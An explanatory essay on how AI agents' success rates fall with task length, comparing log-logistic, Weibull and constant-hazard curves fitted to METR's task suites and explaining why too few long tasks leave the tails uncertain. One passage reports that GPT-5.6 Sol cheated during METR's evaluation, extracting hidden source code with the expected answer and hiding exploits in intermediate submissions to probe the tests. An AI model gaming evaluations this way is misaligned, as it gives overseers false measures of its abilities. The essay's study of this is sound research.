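# Why too few long tasks leave the decline of AI agents' success rates uncertain

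## What is a success curve, and which formulas describe it?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files, read the results and try again. Agents complete short tasks more often than long ones, where the length of a task is the time a skilled person takes to complete it. A success curve gives the probability that a single agent completes a task, as a function of the task's length. Most of the public data behind such curves come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

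Researchers have proposed several formulas for the curve. The formulas give nearly the same numbers over the task lengths that METR's tests cover well, but they differ for much longer tasks and at very high reliability.

### Human time and runs

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks range from picking out the file most likely to contain a password, which takes a person a few seconds, to writing custom graphics-chip code to speed up a trading simulator, which takes eight hours or more. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026.

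A task's human time is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR measures this by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task. Each timed attempt is called a baseline. METR drops the failed baselines and takes the geometric mean of the successful ones. For example, successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours, while an ordinary average would give two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because people's times on the same task tend to differ by ratios rather than by a fixed number of minutes. Where METR has no usable baseline, a researcher estimates the human time.

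The time a task takes a human depends a good deal on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real issues from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. So human time in this work means the time of a capable newcomer, such as a new hire or freelancer, who knows the field but not the project.

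A collection of small jobs doesn't count as a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current estimates, explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them up. The typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

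Task length means the time a person needs, and METR's fit doesn't use the time the agent spends. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a "two-hour horizon" can often complete tasks that take a person two hours.

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Each agent made about eight runs per task in the original study, and METR now launches six. Every run counts as a pass or a fail. When a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level of human performance. For each run, the analysis uses only the agent, the task, the task's human time, and whether the agent passed, so it treats a failure in the first minute the same as a failure at the last step.

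### From runs to a time horizon

METR turns these passes and fails into a curve with the formula

P(success) = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the task's human time, and METR estimates h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how sharply that probability falls as tasks get longer.

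METR estimates h and β by finding the values that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as building crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can do one task in a family can often do the others. To keep large families from dominating the estimates, METR weights each task in this fit by one over the square root of its family's size. A task from a family of sixteen therefore counts a quarter as much as a task on its own.

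METR finds the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the curve and the horizon more formally. The success curve at t is the agent's average success probability over all tasks of human time t in the pool that the suite represents. The horizon for a success rate q is the t at which that average equals q.

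A 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so an agent's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap. It randomly resamples task families, then tasks, then runs from the data, refits the curve each time, and measures how much the estimated horizon changes. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also warns in the note that the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement of how an agent does on easier tasks, because two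 parameters fix the whole curve. If an agent improves only on very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can go down.

### Hazard, and three formulas

Two of the three formulas come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate of failing per unit of time, given no failure so far. For agents, time is measured by how long the task takes a human. If success falls from 50% on sixty-minute tasks to 49% on sixty-one-minute tasks, the hazard at that length is about 2% per human-minute. For a success curve S(t), the hazard is −S′(t)/S(t).

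A medical study follows the same patients through time, whereas a success curve compares different tasks of different lengths and includes only how each one ended. Using the curve to describe what happens during a single task requires what Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls a prefix assumption, that a task of t human-minutes behaves like one common failure process that runs for t minutes. The formulas can fit the data well whether or not this assumption holds.

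**Constant hazard.** Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, that the hazard never changes. The curve is then an exponential decline,

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

with a single parameter. The 50% horizon h becomes a half-life, as for a radioactive isotope, and the hazard is ln 2/h everywhere. With a half-life of two hours it is about 0.58% per human-minute.

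Ord reasons that a task consists of many steps, each of which can end the attempt. Suppose the steps are equally long, each has the same chance of failure, failures are independent, and the agent has to complete every step. The success probabilities then multiply, so success falls exponentially with the number of steps. The steps need not be equal, as long as the chance of success depends only on total human time, so that one sixty-minute task is as risky as six ten-minute tasks in a row. Doubling the human time then squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25% chance of completing two in a row, which is how Ord explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task cannot simply do two of them to complete a sixteen-hour task.

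If this account were right, it would also suggest that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, since a failed step sinks the attempt. Ord offered it as a rough regularity and a sensible default, and noted an exception from the start. The people in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would fall to about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. People may be better at repairing their errors, or the human curve may mix people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if each person had a constant hazard.

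**Log-logistic.** METR's own formula looks different from an exponential mainly because it contains logarithms. Taking them out gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

which statisticians call the log-logistic curve. It is an ordinary S-shaped logistic curve when human time is on a logarithmic scale.

The idea comes from item response theory in educational testing, which models the chance that a student answers a question correctly as a logistic function of the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. In the standard version, statisticians estimate both ability and difficulty from the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance to the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so an agent's ability is the logarithm of its horizon, an easily understood length of time. They also fit one slope per agent, whereas the standard two-parameter version fits one per question.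 This requires fewer parameters because there are far fewer agents than tasks.

On this view, each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from two hours to four. The odds of success are (h/t)^β. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has even odds at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 (80%) at thirty minutes. The curve still has a hazard, even though this reasoning doesn't concern what happens during a task. Zhao points out that the hazard rises and then falls if β is above 1, and falls throughout if β is 1 or less. With β = 1 the hazard is 1/(h + t), so for the same agent it is half as high at the two-hour mark as at the start.

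(Published slopes need some care. METR's fit uses logarithms to base 2, and Zhao gives the conversion: divide the size of that slope by ln 2 to get β. A slope of 0.69 per doubling is the same thing as β = 1.)

**Weibull.** Hamilton (2026) doubted that a constant hazard was plausible, since hazards in biology rarely are constant. People face a high risk of death in infancy, a low one for decades, and a rising one in old age. Hamilton also had in mind a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person, and lives longer, without getting a thousand times as much cancer, probably because large animals have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Perhaps some agents, too, become less likely to fail the further they get. The standard way to allow for this is the Weibull curve,

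S(t) = exp(−ln 2·(t/h)^κ),

where h is again the 50% horizon and κ controls how the hazard changes. With κ above 1 the hazard rises, as in a car part that wears out. With κ below 1 it falls, so that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the beginning. At κ = 0.6, for instance, the hazard drops by about a quarter with every doubling of human time.

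Hamilton cautions that the tasks in METR's data that take people longer are also generally more difficult, so all of these curves partly reflect how success changes with difficulty as well as with human time.

Setting κ = 1 in the Weibull formula gives exp(−ln 2·t/h), which equals 2^(−t/h). The constant-hazard curve is therefore a special case of the Weibull curve, and Ord observes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the Weibull curve will always fit at least as well. Neither the log-logistic nor the Weibull curve is a special case of the other, and each has two parameters, so neither has a built-in advantage in fit.

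### Horizons at other success rates

Each formula can be solved for t, the human time at which the probability of success equals a chosen value p. For the constant-hazard curve, setting 2^(−t/h) = p and taking logarithms gives t = h·ln(p)/ln(1/2). For the log-logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) rearranges to (t/h)^β = (1 − p)/p, so t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). METR (2026), a research note on modelling assumptions, uses this formula for its 80% horizons. For the Weibull curve, taking logarithms gives (t/h)^κ = ln(1/p)/ln 2, so t = h·(ln(1/p)/ln 2)^(1/κ).

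The table works out the 80% horizon for an agent whose 50% horizon is two hours.

| Curve | p-horizon | 80% horizon for h = 2 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant-hazard | h·ln(p)/ln(1/2) | 39 minutes |
| Log-logistic | h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β) | 30 minutes if β = 1, 21 minutes if β = 0.8 |
| Weibull | h·(ln(1/p)/ln 2)^(1/κ) | 34 minutes if κ = 0.9, 18 minutes if κ = 0.6 |

The shape values are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to β from 1 down to about 0.77. Hamilton's estimates of κ for leading models lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

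The constant-hazard curve has no adjustable shape, so its 80% horizon must be 0.322 times its 50% horizon. Ord tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The web version of Ord's essay, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), also gives horizons for higher success rates under the same curve. The 90% horizon is about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon is 1/700. An agent with a two-hour half-life would therefore reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of under two minutes.

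The other two formulas, the Weibull and the log-logistic, can each match any pair of 50% and 80% horizons, so those two numbers are not enough to determine which formula is right. For example, a Weibull curve with κ of about 0.82 has an 80% horizon of thirty minutes, the same as the log-logistic curve with β = 1.

### Two meanings of "exponential"

METR is best known for a different curve, which shows horizons growing from each generation of agents to the next. Kwa and colleagues first fit a success curve to each agent, then plot the resulting 50% horizons against the agents' release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. For agents released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days. This is exponential growth over calendar time across many agents, whereas Ord's half-life describes how one agent's success rate declines exponentially as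 tasks take humans longer. Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to fit the success curves, so either pattern could hold without the other.

The success curve is easy to confuse with the growth trend. METR's answer to the question "Have you considered alternative curve fits?" covers only the growth trend, comparing exponential growth with linear and hyperbolic alternatives. Kwa and colleagues also call the decline in success "exponential" at one point, but there they fitted a straight line relating the success rate, averaged over all models, to the logarithm of human time, which does not imply a constant hazard.

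The two patterns are connected in one respect. If each agent has a constant hazard, halving the hazard doubles its horizon at every success rate, so a hazard that halves every seven months would produce horizons that double every seven months. In the web version, Ord extends this to success curves of any shape, but it doesn't hold for all of them. With a Weibull curve and κ = 0.6, halving the hazard at every point multiplies all the horizons by about 3.2. Estimates of how much agents' hazard has fallen therefore depend on the formula for the success curve, even when everyone agrees on how fast the horizons are growing.

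## How many long tasks are there, and why so few?

METR has estimated horizons with three suites of tasks: Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0) from March 2025, TH1.1 from January 2026, and TH2 from November 2026. In TH1.0 and TH1.1, the great majority of tasks take a person less than eight hours. The long end of each agent's success curve depends on a few dozen tasks at most, and nobody has measured how long most of the longest ones take a person.

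### What the suites contain

The 170 tasks in TH1.0 came from three collections, which Kwa and colleagues describe. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single-step tasks that take a person one to thirty seconds. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 that take from about a minute to many hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. People had eight hours for each of these, so their human time is the time limit rather than the time anyone needed to finish. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours of human time, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

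Only 14 of the 170 tasks in TH1.0 took people eight hours or more, and half of those are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The shortest tasks are all single steps, so subject varies with length. If an agent is good at machine learning, its success curve will look flatter at the long end, and with so few long tasks it's hard to tell whether the subject or the length is responsible.

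To make TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, dropped 15, and rewrote some of the old ones. The added tasks came from HCAST and had been left out of the original study, but had since passed METR's quality checks. The rewritten or dropped tasks typically had a confusing description, a scoring error, or a loophole that let an agent score well without doing the work. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in 79 families.

| | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
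| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Share of the suite | 8% | 14% |
| Longest human time | 16 hours | under 30 hours |

The long tasks added in TH1.1 helped narrow the uncertainty. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval was 4.4 times the estimated horizon on TH1.0, and METR reports that it was 2.3 times on TH1.1. METR still called the intervals very wide. The change of suite also shortened the estimated recent doubling time of the horizon from 165 days to 131.

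### How a few tasks can set a horizon

According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, TH1.0 also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that included GPT-5's horizon. (These are different from the 14 tasks that take eight hours or more.) The essay argues that this is far too few to support large conclusions about when artificial general intelligence will arrive or whether the United States is ahead of China.

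The essay's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its success rate should therefore be below 50% on longer tasks, but it passed almost 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points. The horizon is still only 59 minutes because the agent failed every run on tasks of two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

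METR's 50% and 80% horizons for this agent imply that the fitted log-logistic curve has a slope β of about 1. At the logarithmic midpoint of the one-to-two-hour band, the curve predicts a success rate of about 41%, well below the observed rate. At the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band, it predicts about 26%, but the agent completed none of those tasks. For tasks of half an hour to an hour, the curve falls below the 95% interval around the observed success rate. If the agent had completed a few of the two-to-four-hour tasks, its horizon would have been longer.

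METR's fit uses all 170 tasks, so the horizon doesn't depend on 14 of them alone. But success on ten-minute tasks is evidence about two-hour tasks only if the log-logistic curve correctly describes how success declines between them. The estimate depends more on the choice of curve when there are fewer tasks near the horizon.

More runs on the same tasks don't reduce the uncertainty much. Suppose that, like GPT-5, an agent always passes a third of the tasks near its horizon, always fails a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose also that it has a 50% chance of passing each run on a mixed task. With five tasks near its horizon and one run on each, the measured success rate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Six runs per task reduce this only to 19 points, and even unlimited runs leave it at 18, because the remaining error comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite.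 With 31 tasks and six runs each, the standard error would be 8 points. The real errors are larger because results within a task family are correlated.

These errors are large compared with the differences between the formulas. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the constant-hazard curve predicts a 25% chance of success on 24-hour tasks, and the log-logistic curve with β = 1 predicts 33%. Five tasks are too few to detect a gap of 8 percentage points.

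### Missing human times

The task counts overstate how much is known about long tasks, because many of these tasks have no measured human time. About 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, lack a usable baseline. A METR statistician recalled that only about 5 of the 30 longest had one. If that is right, about five in six of the longest tasks lack one, compared with about one in five of the others.

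For some tasks METR substitutes an expert's estimate, and for others it uses the time someone took while testing that the task worked. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, calls the times for long tasks "guesstimated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and gives this as one reason not to take the newest horizons literally. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the fit treats a guess of twenty hours as a precisely known number, just like an average of several timed attempts.

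### Why long tasks are hard to make

Human baselines take a lot of expert time. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of them, totaling 2,529 hours. Of these, 558 were for HCAST and RE-Bench, and only 286 of those succeeded. The baselines for these two collections took several researcher-years, and the set is still incomplete.

Failures make the working time needed to measure a task rise faster than the task's length. People succeed on only a little over 20% of twelve-hour tasks, so METR would need nearly five attempts, on average, to get one success. Those attempts could take almost sixty hours of professional time if nobody gave up early, and they would produce a single measurement. Sometimes nobody succeeds, and METR has to use an estimate instead.

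Dropping the failed attempts may also make the estimated human times too short. If slower people run out of time or give up, the successful attempts come disproportionately from faster people. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, and has asked METR for the data to check this.

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. Each evaluation involves over a thousand runs, so grading them all by hand would take a lot of work. But projects that take a person several days rarely come with a complete specification and an automatic test of success. They tend to depend on colleagues, earlier conversations, and knowledge that nobody has written down.

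This makes the suite's long tasks unusual for long work. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. So even a well-estimated success curve for METR's long tasks could overstate how often agents succeed at most jobs of the same length.

METR requires tasks that can't be split into independent parts, and Cotra argues that such tasks become rarer as length increases. A typical one-hour task, such as debugging one failing test, is almost impossible to divide among several people, because the right next step depends on everything that came before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they affect one another. Someone writing the game's rules finds that they need to know how the graphics work, so it's probably fastest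 for one person to do the whole thing in a day.

By contrast, a team can split up a month of work by writing a design document, dividing the project into pieces, and having several people work on them at once. Teams nearly always divide projects that take years of labour this way. Cotra can think of few tasks that intrinsically take a year. Cotra's possible example is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year before proving it. Most large software projects seem to Cotra more like collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

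If this is right, METR can't fill the long end of the suite just by spending more money, and it's also less clear what the success curve means at those lengths. In the extreme case, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing the work and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, so Cotra expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

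One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This would rate a job as low in difficulty if it takes one person a year but a hundred people could finish it in a week. It would also change the horizontal axis of the success curve, so a formula that fits success rates plotted against one person's time might not fit them when plotted against a team's.

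The shape of the curve also depends on which long tasks are chosen. Agents have written a C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that Cotra says would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. These jobs had very precise specifications. Success would decline slowly in a suite with many such tasks at the long end, and probably quickly in one with long, loosely defined projects.

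### When agents reached the end of TH1.1

Within weeks of its release, TH1.1 was too easy for the best agents. In its progress report for February 2026, METR describes the expanded suite as "nearly saturated" and says that measuring stronger agents would require longer tasks.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, so the improvement that TH1.1 had brought for Opus 4.5 did not carry over to Opus 4.6.

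Cotra also counts 19 software-engineering tasks in the data that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, which left only five that it never solved. (METR's count of 31 long tasks is higher partly because it includes tasks of exactly eight hours.)

An agent has to fail some long tasks before anyone can tell where its success rate falls to 50%, and the estimate can depend heavily on one or two of those tasks. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's curve is log-logistic with β = 1, and the only evidence is one run on each of five 16-hour tasks. The best-fitting horizon is then h = 16·p/(1 − p) hours, where p is the share of tasks passed. Two passes give a horizon of about 11 hours, three give 24 hours, and four give 64 hours. Five passes give no finite horizon, because a larger h always makes the observed results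 more probable.

METR's actual estimates move less than this, since the shorter tasks also constrain the curve. But the example shows why the intervals' upper limits are so high. Some of METR's bootstrap samples contain few of the long tasks that the agent failed, so their fitted curves decline very slowly and reach 50% far beyond the longest task. The 66-hour upper limit for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of any task in TH1.1, so it depends on the log-logistic formula holding at lengths where METR had no data.

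On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current estimates, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". It also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, drawing on a report in The Decoder, explains that only 5 of the 228 tasks are at the 16-hour end of the suite.

| Agent | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
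| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | TH1.1 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this doesn't mean that METR measured the stronger agent better. The intervals account for the random choice of tasks and runs, but not for the possibility that the log-logistic formula is wrong for tasks longer than any in the suite. This possibility matters more as an agent's horizon approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks.

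Cheating then made the remaining long tasks harder to use. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs in which the agent exploited a flaw or broke a task's rules. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. Rescoring every run on one of the suite's five longest tasks from pass to fail lowers the success rate on those five tasks by 20 percentage points.

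### The longer tasks of TH2

METR published its first results from TH2 on 20 November 2026. In the post's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones.

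*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, somewhat shorter than the 131 days METR found with TH1.1.

The horizon that METR now reports for GPT-6 Astra is a working week, or about 40 hours. This is well inside the interval that TH1.1 gave for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, so the older suite couldn't have ruled out that Opus 4.6 already had the same horizon. Cotra guessed in March that horizons on software tasks like those in TH1.1 would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The TH2 figure is lower but comes from a different mix of tasks, so it doesn't show that the guess was wrong.

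TH2 extends the range of lengths, but the human times in it are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, and errors in them can affect which formula fits best. If METR's estimates were all too high by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the shape of the curve wouldn't change. If they are too high mainly for the longest tasks, success will seem to decline more slowly than it does. Suppose tasks labelled as 40 hours really take 20, while the eight-hour labels are correct. Agents will then succeed more often on the "40-hour" tasks than they would on tasks that really take 40 hours, and a constant-hazard curve could look like one with a falling hazard.

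METR also included some tasks that require judgment and no program can score. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff graded the designs. None was good enough to use. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a grade of "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because there are few of these tasks, it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve on them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

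Evidence from AI companies' own work also suggests that the tasks in METR's earlier suites are easier than ordinary work. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on the automatically checkable tasks in METR's original suite. The investor and author Ramez Naam estimated 80% horizons for real work from internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports his estimates as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high, or about 5 and 11 hours. Both sets of estimates could be right for their own pools of tasks, but the gap means that adding long tasks of a different kind could change the curve's shape even if METR timed them all perfectly.

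## Where do the curves agree, and how far apart do they end up?

A single imaginary agent with a 50% horizon h is enough to compare the three formulas. The numbers below use realistic parameters that were not fitted to a particular agent's results. The agent's log-logistic curve has β = 0.8, near the flatter end of what METR finds.

For a fair comparison, the Weibull and log-logistic curves should have the same 50% horizon and the same slope there. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the slope at the horizon is −β/4 for the log-logistic curve and −κ·(ln 2)/2 for the Weibull curve. Setting these equal gives κ = β/(2·ln 2), or about 0.577. Ord notes that the estimates for real agents cluster around 0.6, which is close to this value. Near the horizon, the success rate on both curves falls by about two percentage points when tasks get 10% longer. The constant-hazard curve has no second parameter,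 so it can match their horizon but not their slope, and its success rate falls by just over three points.

| Task length | Log-logistic | Weibull | Constant-hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| h/100 | 97.5% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| h/10 | 86.3% | 83.2% | 93.3% |
| h/4 | 75.2% | 73.2% | 84.1% |
| h/2 | 63.5% | 62.8% | 70.7% |
| h | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 36.5% | 35.6% | 25% |
| 4h | 24.8% | 21.4% | 6.3% |
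| 8h | 15.9% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 20h | 8.3% | 2.0% | 0.0001% |
| 80h | 2.9% | 0.02% | effectively zero |

The two-parameter curves stay close together throughout the middle of the table. At 0.18 times the horizon, the log-logistic curve is at 80% and the Weibull curve is at 77.5%. At 5.7 times the horizon, they are at 20% and 15%. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, that range runs from 21 minutes to 11 hours.

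Even these gaps are larger than they would be in practice, because the example forces the curves to meet at 50%. A Weibull curve fitted to data could shift sideways. With a 50% horizon 13% longer and κ = 0.575, it stays within three percentage points of the log-logistic curve between 80% and 20% success. The success rate measured on 31 tasks near one length has a standard error of about 8 points, so a three-point gap would be too small to detect. The close match in the middle does not bring the tails closer, since the shifted Weibull curve still gives only 0.03% success at eighty times the original horizon.

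The original two curves never differ by more than 7 percentage points beyond the horizon, or by more than about 3 below it, but the ratio between them grows on long tasks. At 8, 20 and 80 times the horizon, the log-logistic success rate is 1.6, 4 and about 170 times the Weibull rate, respectively. A benchmark that counts passes and fails can only detect differences in percentage points, but the ratio matters a great deal to anyone who depends on rare successes or needs failures to be rare.

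The constant-hazard curve is easier to tell apart from the other two. It is 19 points below the log-logistic curve at four times the horizon, although the gap would be smaller for an agent with a steeper log-logistic curve.

### Tasks far beyond the horizon

The curves separate because doubling a task's length changes the success rate differently under each formula. On the log-logistic curve, doubling the length divides the odds of success by 2^β, which is 1.74 here. On the Weibull curve, it raises the probability of success to the power 2^κ, which is about 1.49. On the constant-hazard curve, it squares the probability.

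Dividing the odds lowers the success rate only mildly when success is already rare. If each curve has fallen to 1%, one more doubling of task length takes the log-logistic curve to 0.6%, the Weibull curve to 0.1% and the constant-hazard curve to 0.01%.

For very long tasks, the log-logistic formula simplifies to S(t) ≈ (h/t)^β. This is a power law, so every doubling of task length reduces the success rate by about the same fraction. The Weibull curve with κ below 1 is a "stretched exponential", which declines exponentially in a power of task length instead of in length itself. It falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential but eventually faster than any power law.

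The hazards follow the same order. At the horizon, the log-logistic and Weibull curves have the same hazard, slightly more than half the constant hazard. At 80 times the horizon, the Weibull hazard is about 1/11 of the constant hazard, and the log-logistic hazard is about 1/70 of it.

A success curve can have a power-law tail even if the agent doesn't get safer as it works. Zhao shows that a log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less can arise when each task has a constant hazard but the hazard varies between tasks. The few successes on very long tasks would then come mostly from tasks with unusually low hazards.

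What this means for someone who wants to assign an agent a month-long task depends on how many times longer the task is than the agent's time horizon. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours.

- **For an agent with a two-hour horizon,** about as long as GPT-5's, a month is a little over eighty horizons. The log-logistic curve gives it roughly 3 successes in 100 such tasks, and the Weibull curve fewer than 2 in 10,000. On the constant-hazard curve the attempt is hopeless.
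- **For an agent with a 21-hour horizon,** a month is eight horizons. The three curves give about one success in 6, one in 10 and one in 256.
- **For an agent with a 40-hour horizon,** the working week that Faisal reports for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra, a month is just over four horizons. The three success rates are 24%, 21% and 5.5%.

So if this example's slopes are about right, the two-parameter curves nearly agree on month-long tasks for the best current agents, because a month is close to those agents' horizon. The curves now diverge on longer tasks. For a year of work, about 2,000 hours, the log-logistic curve gives a 4% success rate and the Weibull curve 0.13%.

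Retrying may help less than these rates suggest. If each attempt had an independent 16% chance of success, four attempts would give about even odds of at least one success. But Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran an agent on the same task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% predicted by a log-logistic fit with independent runs. A 16% success rate could therefore mean that the agent can do about one in six month-long tasks and will usually fail again on retries of the others.

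Dividing the work may help more. Suppose a month of work splits cleanly into 21 eight-hour pieces, and a person can check each piece when it is finished. An agent with a 40-hour horizon then succeeds on 78% of the pieces under the log-logistic curve, 76% under the Weibull and 87% under constant hazard. These are fairly similar, so the choice of formula hardly affects the plan. However, METR wouldn't count such a project as a month-long task. None of its tasks involve repeated exchanges with a person either, so its data provide little evidence about the common case in between, where a manager looks at unfinished work every few days and gives advice.

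The true curve may follow none of the three formulas at these lengths. METR's TH1.1 suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and a month of work is more than five times that long. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why the roughly straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should continue for longer tasks. Difficulty could level off for a stretch, so that agents do about as well on a month of work as on a week, or it could rise abruptly. A good fit on the existing tasks can't rule out either possibility.

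### Horizons at 99% and 99.9%

The part of the curve that covers short tasks matters to people who need a reliable agent. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures have serious consequences and people can't easily check the results.

The next table gives horizons on the same three curves for an agent whose 50% horizon is 40 hours. Its figures are also illustrative and are not estimates for GPT-6 Astra.

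| Success rate | Log-logistic | Weibull | Constant-hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 7.1 hours | 5.6 hours | 12.9 hours |
| 90% | 2.6 hours | 1.5 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 98% | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 8 minutes | 94 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 26 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

The constant-hazard curve now gives the longest horizons. Its 99% horizon is about 4.5 times the log-logistic horizon and 22 times the Weibull horizon. Its 99.9% horizon is about 8 times the log-logistic horizon and 120 times the Weibull horizon.

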